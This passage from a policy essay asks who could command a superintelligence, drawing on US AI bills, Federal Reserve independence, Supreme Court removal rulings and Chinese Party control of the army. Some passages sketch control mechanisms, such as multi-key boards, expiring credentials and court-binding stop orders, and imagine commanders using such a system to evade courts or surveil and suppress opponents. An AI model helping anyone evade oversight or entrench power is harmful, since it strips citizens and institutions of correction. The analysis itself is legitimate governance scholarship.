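A president who resolved the remaining ambiguities would regain much of the power that the legislature had tried to keep. If the system resolved them, that power would pass to the people who had trained it. Courts could give binding answers, but not within hours. Before voting, legislators could reduce the problem by asking the system how it would apply a draft to a thousand imaginary cases, publishing the answers and rewriting the clauses that produced bad ones. They would need some independent way to check that the system's later behavior matched its answers.

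Telling the system to follow the majority would not fill the gaps, because majority preferences may be inconsistent. Suppose three equal groups of legislators rank the uses of spare computing power as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Medicine | Defense | Industry |
| B | Defense | Industry | Medicine |
| C | Industry | Medicine | Defense |

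Two of three groups prefer medicine to defense, two prefer defense to industry, and two prefer industry to medicine. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle. If the legislature votes on two options at a time, the result depends on which pair comes first, so the leaders who arrange the agenda can choose the winner. Handing command to a legislature might therefore give much of it to a few leaders like Rayburn.

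### What Congress has done about advanced AI

The bills before Congress in 2026 would all leave the daily decisions to someone outside Congress. The most far-reaching, introduced on 23 September by Senator Bernie Sanders (S. 5493) and Representative Greg Casar (H.R. 10538), would forbid the United States to build a superintelligence, so no branch would command one.

Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than being far better than the best humans at nearly everything, and a prosecutor could argue that some existing models already meet it. The definition also covers any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing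 the US government.

The ban would apply to any "person or entity". American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, so the bill should name the Pentagon if the sponsors want the ban to cover it as well as the companies.

The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a level that dozens of existing models have reached. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors also want the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce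 Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders).

A cabinet department normally answers to the president, so the bill would give the executive control over how Congress's rule is carried out. A president who disliked the pause could quickly staff the department with friends of the industry and have them issue weak rules, while one who liked it could leave posts empty for years. Sanders's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would leave that control with Congress, because its ban on new data centers would last until Congress enacted protections against the dangers of AI.

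| Bill | Main sponsors | Main effect | Who would apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 | Sanders and Casar | bans superintelligence and pauses advanced AI | a new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| S. 2938 | Josh Hawley | compulsory tests of the most powerful models | the Energy Department |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (draft) | Jay Obernolte | gives an existing AI standards center a basis in law | the Commerce Department |
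| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Marsha Blackburn | makes developers take care to prevent foreseeable harm, and requires reports on lost jobs | the Labor Department, for the reports |

Hawley's bill, which has been in committee since September 2025, would give Congress the most information before it decided anything. Developers would have to join a testing program or pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. They would also have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the energy secretary could change that definition only with Congress's approval, as Congress Docket explains. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress would receive the program's test results and consider further steps, including, according to LegisTrack, national-level intervention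 if AI approached superintelligence. The bill does not settle who would then command the system.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reported that the Sanders-Casar bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, even though some employees of AI companies endorsed it. After the Democrats won in November, Sanders called on the new majority to pass the ban and the pause, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that action could not wait until 2027, according to Common Dreams.

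The elections did not clearly show what voters think about superintelligence. About 33 restrictive local measures on data centers passed, but Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that their supporters were worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. Landes also doubts that all Democrats would support a bill with 20-year prison sentences. Bills die when a Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs in January 2027. The Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and Trump could veto anything that passed.

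The new majority could create a committee much more easily than a department. The two houses can set up a joint committee by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. Arthur Vandenberg tried this for atomic energy in September 1945, and the Senate agreed within three weeks, but the House did not act. The resolution could give such a committee the power to issue subpoenas, but only a statute could give it the legal right to be "fully and currently informed". Senate Republicans could still block the resolution by refusing to end debate. The House could avoid that obstacle by setting up its own committee by a simple majority.

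## The Federal Reserve as a model for an independent commander

Congress could also give command of a superintelligence to a body that neither it nor the president controls from day to day. It already does something similar by letting the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, set interest rates. The Fed can raise rates just before an election. President Trump wanted lower rates, but the Fed did this in September 2026 under Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had appointed as chairman in May, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry*.

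The Fed's board has seven governors, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Each term lasts 14 years and one ends every two years, so a president can normally fill only two seats in a four-year term, though resignations may open more. The president can remove a governor only "for cause". As the Supreme Court explained in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Fed also sets its own budget, free of congressional control. It pays its costs from its own income, mostly interest on bonds, and normally sends what is left to the Treasury. The governors set interest rates with five presidents of regional Fed banks, which commercial banks own.

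Congress kept control of the goals. The law requires the Fed to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Economists say that such a bank has independence over its instruments but not over its goals. Congress never defined "stable prices", however, and the Fed itself settled on 2% inflation in 2012. In Britain, the government itself sets the Bank of England's inflation target, and the bank's governor must write a public letter explaining any miss of more than one percentage point.

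### Why a government might tie its own hands

The economists Robert Barro and David Gordon published the standard argument for this arrangement in 1983, building on work by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Unexpected inflation raises output for a while, because employers have already agreed wages and those wages are now worth less. A government that dislikes inflation but wants extra output will try to make this loss as small as possible:

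*L* = ½π² + ½λ(*y* − *k*)², where *y* = π − πᵉ.

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, *y* is output above its normal level, *k* is the extra output the government wants, and λ is the weight it gives to output. Once people have formed their expectations, the government's best choice is π = λ(πᵉ + *k*)/(1 + λ).

Let λ be 0.5 and *k* be 4. If the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it, its best choice is to break the promise and allow 1.33%, which raises output by the same amount. The next year people expect 1.33%, and its best choice becomes 1.78%, then 1.93% the year after. Inflation settles at λ*k*, or 2%, where people expect exactly the inflation they get and output is back to normal.

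| Situation | Inflation | Extra output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government keeps its promise | 0% | 0% | 4.0 |
| It surprises people who believed it | 1.33% | 1.33% | 2.7 |
| People have learned to expect inflation | 2% | 0% | 6.0 |

The government makes a sensible choice at each step and still ends up worse off than if it had been unable to choose. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed letting a central banker who cares less about output than the government does make the decision instead. If the banker's weight on output, λ, is 0.1, inflation settles at 0.4%, and output is no lower. But this banker does less to cushion shocks. If an oil crisis would by itself cut output by 3%, the government in this example would limit the fall to 2% by letting inflation rise one percentage point, while the banker would let output fall by 2.7%. Rogoff therefore recommended a banker who cares less about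 output than the public does but doesn't ignore it.

The best-known evidence is a 1993 comparison of 16 rich countries by Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers. Between 1955 and 1988, inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, so low inflation seemed to have no downside.

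Other economists soon doubted that independence was the cause of low inflation. Adam Posen argued that countries with a financial industry strongly opposed to inflation get both an independent bank and low inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that the link largely disappeared once they allowed for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade and past inflation. In poorer countries, a central bank's legal independence is a poor predictor of inflation, and the rate at which governments replace its governor is a better one.

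Turkey has since become a clearer case. In March 2021 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed the head of the central bank two days after it raised interest rates, and the bank later cut rates while prices were climbing. Annual inflation rose from about 16% to above 85% in October 2022. Energy prices rose everywhere in those years, but few countries had inflation near Turkey's. The evidence suggests that independence helps when politicians respect it, but that a statute alone cannot make them respect it.

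### What a commander would be tempted to do

The Barro-Gordon argument applies best to the risk a government runs by using a system before its safety tests are finished. Let π now stand for that risk and *y* for the government's lead over a rival country. If the rival runs as much risk as it expects the government to run, the government gains a lead only by running more risk than the rival expects. With the same numbers as before, both countries end up running two units of risk and neither is ahead. A commander who cared less about the lead would accept less risk, and the rival might then accept less too.

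But a rival that expects caution may take the chance to get ahead, whereas workers who expect low inflation are not trying to defeat the central bank. An independent commander would therefore calm a rival that was racing out of fear, but would fall behind if the rival wanted to win.

Elections tempt presidents to put pressure on the Fed. Before the 1972 election, Richard Nixon pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to keep interest rates low, and the White House taping system recorded some of their conversations. The Fed kept policy loose, even though the law protected Burns's independence. Historians disagree about how much Nixon's pressure mattered, since Burns had his own reasons for the policy and an oil crisis caused much of the inflation that followed. A president in command of a superintelligence could order it to deliver a new drug or cheaper electricity just before an election,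 whether or not the result was ready. An independent commander could make this harder by publishing its schedule a year ahead, as central banks do with their meetings.

Using the system against political opponents doesn't fit the model. A government gains nothing from inflation that everyone expects, but a president who reads the opposition's messages gains even if the opposition expects it. Independence would have to serve as insurance instead. Each party knows that it will sometimes lose the presidency, and a party that feared a hostile president with a superintelligence would have good reason to block the project, or even to refuse to leave office, so both parties might prefer a commander that neither controlled.

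For that to work, the parties would have to believe in the commander's independence. The Supreme Court quotes Alexander Hamilton's 1790 warning that the mere "suspicion" of political direction would erode a national bank's credit. People can check a central bank's decisions against prices in the shops, but an opposition party that suspected a secret order to a superintelligence would have no comparable test.

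Rogoff's remedy also depends on choosing the right person. A president who wants a cautious central banker can estimate a candidate's λ from years of speeches and votes on interest rates. No candidate has a record of commanding a superintelligence, and the public would need to know more than one number, because a commander might be cautious about safety but reckless about privacy.

### What voters can reasonably delegate

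Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may let unelected officials make policy. He thinks the case is good for central banks but weak for many other independent agencies. The table paraphrases his main conditions. The judgements about AI in the last two columns go beyond his book.

| Condition | Setting interest rates | Commanding a superintelligence | Licensing AI developers |
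|---|---|---|---|
| A clear goal that outsiders can measure | met | failed, except for narrow tasks | partly met |
| Settled public preferences about the goal | mostly met | failed | partly met |
| Politicians cannot credibly promise to stick to it | met | met | met |
| Tools that outside experts expect to work | mostly met | unknown | doubtful |
| No large choices about who gains, or about values | disputed | failed | partly met |
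| Legislators able to judge the results | met | doubtful | depends on what the agency publishes |

The Federal Reserve model fails for a superintelligence first because the commander would lack a comparably clear goal. A central bank told to "keep inflation near 2%" knows what to do, and everyone else can tell whether it has succeeded. Statisticians outside the Fed measure inflation, so the Fed does not grade its own work. A commander told to "use the superintelligence for the public good" would have little guidance and could defend almost any order, and nobody could show that the order had failed.

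Commanding a superintelligence also fails Tucker's conditions because it would involve constant choices about who gains. Suppose the system has a spare month of computing power. It could look for a treatment for dementia, which mostly affects old people, or for malaria, which mainly kills small children in Africa. Or it could design driverless trucks, which would make almost everything in shops a little cheaper but put many drivers out of work. An expert has no better claim than a voter to decide among these uses, and those conditions would leave the decision to elected legislators.

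This objection partly applies to central banks too. When they bought huge amounts of bonds after the 2008 financial crisis, they raised the prices of houses and shares, which helped people who already owned them. Tucker himself worries that central bankers have become too powerful. But central banks influence who gains mostly as a side effect of one instrument, and a government can offset much of that effect through taxes and benefits. Deciding who gains would be most of the job for the commander of a superintelligence.

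Some narrow tasks might still suit an independent agency. For example, a legislature could tell the agency to use the system only to keep intruders out of the power grid. The public agrees on that goal, and engineers outside the agency could count the failures. The agency would need to have no practical means of giving the system any other order, because with full credentials it would have general command in practice, even if the law limited it to that one task.

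### Agencies that license and agencies that command

Most proposals for an independent AI authority would give it a veto. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licenses. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to run a licensing scheme.

ControlAI, a campaign group that opposes building superintelligence, proposes in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) that Congress turn the government's AI safety institute into a regulator outside the Commerce Department. Several commissioners would lead it for staggered terms, as at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, and each party would have roughly the same number. Developers would need a license to train a model with more than 10^25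 operations, data centers to run more than 10^17 operations a second, and companies to build applications on a licensed model. A board of experts could order the shutdown of a dangerous system.

The commission could not give any of these systems an order. A company could appeal a bad licensing decision before it had much effect, whereas a commander's bad order might take effect in seconds. The commission also could not spy on anybody by refusing a license, so a corrupt commissioner would have far less to sell than a corrupt commander. Its shutdown power would be more dangerous once hospitals and banks relied on AI, because it could extract considerable concessions from a bank by threatening to switch off the bank's systems.

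ControlAI would forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, so its regulator would try to prevent a superintelligence and never have to decide who commanded one. If a government built one anyway, perhaps in a classified program, a commission set up to license companies might have no authority over it.

ControlAI suggests that fees from AI companies could pay for the regulator, as fees from drug companies help to pay for the Food and Drug Administration. This would free the regulator from yearly budget disputes but make it depend on the industry for its income, so a commission that refused too many licenses would shrink its own budget. The Fed's interest income doesn't create that problem. An agency that commanded a superintelligence could be much more financially independent than the Fed, because it could raise all the money it needed by selling the system's work. Congress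 would then lose its most reliable way to restrain the agency, so any such agency should depend on appropriations, even though a central bank should not.

Proposals for an independent body that would run such a system itself are much rarer. One of the closest is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban the work everywhere else and share the benefits. This would take command away from any single president, but the member governments would still have to decide who gives the consortium's system its orders. Hastings-Woodhouse's safety board would have only a veto. Neither plan would give a Fed-like board full command, perhaps because few people would trust one with it.

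### The law after the rulings of June 2026

For 91 years, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* allowed Congress to protect agency heads from dismissal by the president. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), over policy. Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members did not exercise the president's executive power. Congress gave the heads of dozens of agencies the same protection.

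On 29 June 2026, in a case about another FTC member, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025, saying that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", the same words Congress used to protect the atomic energy commissioners in 1946. According to *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in the name of the United States, and the president must be able to dismiss at will the people who exercise that power.

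This ruling would apply to most designs for an AI authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) highlights the Court's broadest statement, that an agency exercises executive power whenever it carries out a law "against private parties". Refusing a company a license surely qualifies, and giving orders to a superintelligence that defends the country or enforces its laws would qualify even more clearly. A president could therefore remove all of ControlAI's commissioners at once, even if their terms were staggered.

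The Court made an exception for the Fed the same day. In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor, over an allegation that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she took office. The Court voted five to four to let her stay for the time being, because he had given her no proper notice of the charges or chance to answer them. It also held that the Fed's protection is constitutional, reasoning that the Fed follows the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress founded in 1791 and 1816 and kept largely out of the president's hands.

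An independent commander for a superintelligence has no eighteenth-century precedent. The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission, a twentieth-century agency, and the Court has now said that a practice of Congress does not become constitutional by being common in modern times. Congress also could not simply give the job to the Fed. The majority declined, in a footnote, to suggest that Congress could give the Fed more regulatory powers that are only weakly connected to monetary policy.

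Justices on both sides attacked the historical argument. In the Slaughter case, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked in dissent why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. In Cook's case, Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the early banks, unlike the modern Fed, had no sovereign power. They exposed a real weakness, because the Court's economic reasons for independence would apply to any office whose holder faces a strong short-term temptation. Still, the exception looks safer than the 5–4 vote suggests, because Thomas was the only dissenter who called the Fed's protection unconstitutional. The others objected largely to the Court deciding so much so early in the case.

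Even the Fed's protection only slows a president down. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) pointed out that the ruling leaves future presidents room to fire governors if they establish cause more carefully. By 7 August Trump was trying again to fire Lisa Cook, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026). In October he set up a three-member committee and called a closed, four-hour hearing at the White House for 5 November. Cook denies any fraud. Her lawyer complained that one committee member, Trump's adviser Kevin Hassett, had already suggested there were grounds to dismiss her, and said that Cook could not attend before the Fed's meeting on 8 and 9 December, according to Hindustan Times' *Fed Reserve Governor Lisa Cook's lawyer denounces Trump's latest firing bid*.

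### What Congress could still build

An agency that only investigates and reports may still keep its independence. In the Slaughter case, the Supreme Court repeated an older distinction between the power to bring lawsuits and powers of an "investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress. An inspection agency with access to a superintelligence's records, and no authority to license or command, would have the best chance of keeping members whom the president could not dismiss. The law therefore now favors independence for agencies with the least power, which makes it more suitable for independent oversight of a superintelligence than for a commander modeled on the Fed.

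Congress can also limit what a president gains by firing people. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general rules of procedure, so Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. Suppose a board has seven members, with no more than four from one party, and its system accepts an order only with five valid keys. If the president fired the three opposition members, the remaining four could not give an order. Replacements would need the Senate's consent, and the usual law on temporary appointments does not cover members of such boards.

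Under this rule, a president could disable the commander by firing board members but could not take it over that way. Something similar happened in January 2025, when Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board and left it with too few members to decide cases. The country might need the superintelligence while its board had too few members to act. The rule also has to require a majority of all seats, because if it required only a majority of sitting members, a president could take control by firing the opposition. Even with that requirement, a president with a friendly Senate could fill the vacant seats with supporters who officially belonged to neither party.

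The statute would also have to be precise. Brookings' *As technology races forward* (2024) calls expert agencies the first line of defense against advanced AI and says two earlier rulings weakened them. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine to an agency's climate rule. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies about the meaning of unclear laws. Brookings has a point about speed, because Congress cannot foresee every danger. But an agency with a vague mandate over a superintelligence would be dangerous for the reasons Tucker gives, even if the courts allowed it, so the stricter doctrine does some good here.

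The Court argued against independence because, it said, an agency free of the president often becomes subservient to Congress, which controls its money and powers. An agency that also escaped Congress's control would answer to nobody.

### A board that nobody could overrule

The Second Bank of the United States once used its power against an elected president. Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the bank in 1832, won re-election easily, and began to withdraw the government's deposits the next year. The bank's president, Nicholas Biddle, cut back its lending. Some cuts were needed to keep the bank safe, but he cut more than that, and wrote privately that only visible suffering would move Congress. Businesses failed, and the public mostly blamed the bank. The House voted against renewing its charter, and it lost its national role in 1836.

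Biddle could damage the economy, but he needed Congress to vote his way and could not force it to. The head of an agency with a superintelligence could use it to influence each member separately, and could learn of any plan to abolish the agency before its sponsors had finished drafting it. The agency might do this with good intentions, believing that the alternative was to let a reckless president take over.

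Courts would have trouble stopping an independent commander. Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* No. 78 that judges have neither force nor will, and must rely on the executive to carry out their judgments. If a central banker defied a court, United States marshals could remove the banker, and the bank's staff would follow the new management. The commander of a superintelligence might use it to lock the marshals out and cut off their communications. Stronger protection from the president would also leave fewer people with the authority to send anyone to remove the commander.

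Long terms and protection from dismissal would make a bad appointment more dangerous. Cook was still in office more than a year after Trump's letter, which is how the protection should work if she is innocent. A dishonest commander could use a delay that long to make removal impossible. Having seven members gives some protection against a single bad one, but seven people can agree on a plan in secret far more easily than a legislature can, especially if they all believe that only they can be trusted with a superintelligence.

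Several countries have found ways to correct a central bank without taking it over. A 1989 law let New Zealand's finance minister dismiss the central bank's governor for poor performance against a published inflation target. No governor lost the job that way, but each knew what would count as failure. The Bank of England Act of 1998 lets the British Treasury give the bank orders about interest rates in extreme circumstances. An order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. The Treasury would find it hard to use this power without attracting attention, and it has never done so.

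An agency commanding a superintelligence would need to be subject to both kinds of correction, and the system would have to recognize them. The system's makers could have it treat a court's signed order to stop as binding. The agency's keys, like a president's emergency credentials, could expire unless a separate body renewed them. That body would need its own engineers and its own way to cut the system's power, because the commander would have both the motive and the means to persuade the system that the court's order was forged.

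## China: command by the Communist Party

An independent American board in command of a superintelligence would need another body that could overrule it. In China, no other body can overrule the Communist Party, which leads the government, the legislature and the courts. The Party also has its own army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Recruits swear to obey the Party's leadership, and Party newspapers regularly publish attacks on the idea of "nationalizing" the PLA, meaning handing it to the state.

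### How the Party commands its army

The Party raised its first troops in 1927 but did not govern the country until 1949. In December 1929, delegates from one of its armies met at Gutian, a village in Fujian province. Some officers wanted to concentrate on fighting and keep politics out of military decisions, but the delegates adopted a resolution by Mao Zedong stating that the army existed to carry out the Party's political tasks. Xi Jinping, the Party's present leader, brought senior officers to Gutian for a conference in 2014.

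Each commander at the regiment level and above shares authority with a political commissar, a uniformed officer of the same rank who oversees loyalty and personnel. Both sit on the unit's Party committee, which makes the important decisions. In an emergency, the two officers may act first and report to the committee afterwards. A commander who wanted to rebel would have to win over or get rid of the commissar. This protects the Party from its officers, but it doesn't protect citizens if the Party orders its officers to attack them.

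China formally has two Central Military Commissions with the same members, one chosen by the Party's Central Committee and the other elected by the legislature. According to Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, the two choices come four to six months apart, so the commissions could have different chairmen during a handover. The state constitution has put the chairman in charge of the commission's work since 1982, but the Party's charter did not say so until 2017. Before then, soldiers might have wondered whom to follow if the two chairmen disagreed in a crisis.

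Under this "chairman responsibility system", the chairman must approve troop operations, senior appointments and the development of major weapons, according to the commission's internal rules, which Snape quotes from a Chinese journal. He signs every document the commission issues and approves the agenda of its main meetings. Its vice chairmen need his permission to leave Beijing to inspect troops. If China's leaders classed a superintelligence as a major weapon, these rules would put the chairman in command of it without a new law or a vote.

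Earlier chairmen used less of the position's power than Xi does. Under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, the generals who served as vice chairmen had so much freedom that people later spoke of a "vice-chairman responsibility system", according to *CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress* (Mulvenon, 2022). In November 2017, the commission instructed the army to follow Xi's command and "never worry him".

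### Seven members, then two

The Party filled the commission's seven seats in October 2022. Four years later, only two of those men were still members.

| Member in 2022 | Role in 2022 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | chairman | remains chairman |
| Zhang Youxia | vice chairman | the Party expelled him in September 2026 |
| He Weidong | vice chairman | the Party expelled him in October 2025 |
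| Li Shangfu | equipment chief, then defense minister | the Party expelled him in June 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | chief of the joint staff | the Party expelled him in September 2026 |
| Miao Hua | head of political work | the Party expelled him in October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | head of discipline inspection | became vice chairman in October 2025 |

Zhang Youxia had long seemed to be Xi's closest military ally (The Straits Times, *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*). The defense ministry announced an investigation of him and Liu in January 2026, and both lost their seats on the state commission in August (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). In October the Central Committee confirmed their expulsion and promoted Zhang Shengmin, who had made his career investigating other officers, to the Politburo,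 the Party's group of about two dozen top leaders (ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026).

Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) lists the official charges as bribery, disloyalty and forming "self-serving cliques". China Daily (2026) reported that the army's newspaper also accused the two generals of undermining the chairman's ultimate responsibility. The Jamestown Foundation's *More Information Links Zhang Youxia’s Purge to 2027 Preparations* infers from articles in the army's newspaper that Zhang disagreed with Xi about how to develop the armed forces. Wilson (2026), who defends the Party in *China’s Communist Party Turns the Blade on Itself*, argues that this was not a power struggle, since Xi had chosen these generals himself. But leaders often fall out with people they have promoted. No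 independent court or newspaper in China can test the charges.

The removals went far beyond the commission. According to Wilson, only two of the 44 officers elected to the Central Committee in 2022 still have their seats. The October meeting approved penalties for 34 of the committee's full and alternate members, 16 of them from the military, according to RTP's *China promove general responsável por combate à corrupção militar ao Politburo*. Only 162 of the committee's 205 full members attended, Mint reported in *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*.

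It is less clear how much collective command the purge destroyed. Snape argues that the rules had already weakened the commission as a check on its chairman. Saunders, in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, describes a tacit bargain in which the Party left most military matters to the generals in return for their political loyalty. The rules had replaced this bargain on paper, but Xi respected much of it until recently because he could not run the army alone. Saunders explains this with his own principle that "the scarcest resource in government is high-level attention".

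Both accounts could be right, since a chairman may have the legal power to decide everything but too little time to do so. A superintelligence would give him the time, just as it could let an American president supervise every official.

### How the Party steers AI

The Party directs AI partly through bodies it shares with the state. Xi chairs its Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose office also serves as the state's internet regulator. Since 2023, companies have had to register chatbots with this regulator before offering them to the public, and to make them uphold "core socialist values". Another Party commission, founded in 2023, sets priorities for science and technology.

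The Party's charter calls for a cell in any company where at least three Party members work. A cell has no formal right to manage a private company, but the Party can use it to gather information and make its wishes known. State investors also own 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary, which gives them a seat on its board. In March 2025, newspapers reported that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and that some employees of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI laboratories, had given up their passports.

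State plans for AI mainly concern the economy. A 2017 plan aims to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and the "AI Plus" policy of 2025 promotes AI in industry, services and government. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 covers state purchases of computing power, model testing and national monitoring, according to The Cairo Review.

These measures give the Party knowledge, vetoes and great influence, but they do not put it in command of a model. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has held back from taking over laboratories because a takeover could drive away their best researchers and slow their work. It expects that even in a crisis, officials would begin with compulsory access, control of computing power and direct instructions, which can make a private laboratory serve the state without changing its owner.

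A Chinese company would find it much harder to refuse than Anthropic did. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticized financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, the authorities halted his company Ant's initial public offering, which would have been the largest in history. Ant did not challenge the decision in court.

### Is there a state superintelligence project?

No public evidence shows that the Chinese state has a project to build a superintelligence. American advocates of a race sometimes infer one from China's spending. Harris and Harris write that Chinese investments worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for lower prices in China, "could be viewed as" a first decisive move toward a national strategy. They may have meant the trillion yuan (about $140 billion at market exchange rates) that the Bank of China promised in January 2025 to provide to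 the AI industry over five years. Finance for a whole industry, including robots and factories, is weak evidence of a plan to build a superintelligence.

Some Chinese companies say they want to build a superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it the ultimate goal. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in military work. American officials disagree, and one accused DeepSeek in 2025 of willingly helping China's armed forces. Army purchasing notices mention DeepSeek's models, but anyone can download those, so the army could use them without the company's help. China may still have a secret project, since the United States has hidden a secret project from most of Congress before.

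Harris and Harris's other claim, that Xi alone would in practice control a Chinese superintelligence, has much better support. The commission's rules and the removals of 2025 and 2026 are both evidence for it, whether or not anyone has started to build one.

### The two problems of a dictator

Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), argues that every dictator must control a population that might rebel and share power with allies who might overthrow him. No independent authority can enforce a deal between the ruler and his allies, so each side ultimately relies on the threat of violence. Allies have been the greater danger. Of the 303 dictators Svolik counted who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, coups removed 205 and popular uprisings removed 32.

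Solving one problem tends to make the other worse. A ruler who fears the public needs soldiers to suppress it, but soldiers who know he depends on them can demand money, influence or his job. If he keeps the army weak to protect himself from it, he may not have enough troops to suppress mass protests.

An obedient superintelligence could free him from this choice. It could find protest organizers early and direct machines to arrest them, and he would not have to give it anything in return. If it also ran factories and offices, a general strike would do much less damage. A ruler could then control the population without arming men who might turn on him.

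His allies would lose their main protection as well. In a simplified version of Svolik's argument, they rebel if

*p* × *W* > *A*,

where *p* is their chance of winning, *W* is the share of power they would have if they won, and *A* is the share that the ruler leaves them if they do nothing. (They get nothing if they rebel and lose.) Suppose *W* is 70% of all power. If the allies have an even chance of winning, the ruler must leave them at least 35% to keep them from rebelling. If a superintelligence reads their messages and guards his house, and their chance falls to 5%, he can leave them 3.5%.

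The allies might foresee this and act before the system was ready. But Svolik also explains how rulers become personal dictators gradually, through small gains in power that their allies find hard to detect or not worth fighting over. Letting the chairman's office hold the system's credentials might look like one of these small gains, especially since the chairman already approves major weapons.

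The system would also help with corruption in the PLA, a problem that Saunders thinks may be unsolvable. The PLA polices itself through commissars and discipline inspectors, and several of them probably became corrupt. Younger generals or stricter inspectors might not do better, and constant purges could frighten officers into plotting against Xi. An obedient system would take no bribes and have no patron in the officer corps. Officers could still give it false reports, but it could check those reports against fuel deliveries, bank transfers and satellite images.

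In this way, command by the Party could become command by one person without any change in the rules. A system that served the Party as an institution would have to recognize when the chairman was acting against the Party. The chairman would have strong reason to prefer a system loyal to him alone, and under the present rules he would have the final say over which kind the army got.

### The general who refused

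At a meeting in his home on 17 May 1989, Deng Xiaoping decided to impose martial law on Beijing, where students had occupied Tiananmen Square. Deng chaired the military commission but no longer belonged to the Politburo. Zhao Ziyang, the Party's leader, accepted the decision but would not enforce it, according to War on the Rocks. The next day a vice chairman of the commission gave the order to a group of military leaders. A few hours later, the regional headquarters summoned Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the elite 38th Group Army and was in Beijing being treated for kidney stones.

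Xu refused to lead his troops into the city. A military court tried him on 17 March 1990 for disobeying a martial law order, according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025), and he went to prison for five years. A six-hour video of the trial appeared online in November 2025. In it, he pointed out that the students were mixed with the public, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). He also said that he had wanted to avoid bloodshed and not become "a sinner in history", according to Newser's *Secret Trial Video Shows General Who Balked Over Tiananmen* (2025).

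After Xu refused, the 38th Group Army went in under other officers, and its soldiers killed many of the people who died on the night of 3 June. But others also resisted. Seven retired senior officers signed a letter asking the army to stay out of the city. On 20 May, residents surrounded the first convoys and argued with the soldiers, who withdrew after a few days. The leaders needed two more weeks and troops from many parts of the country to reach the square.

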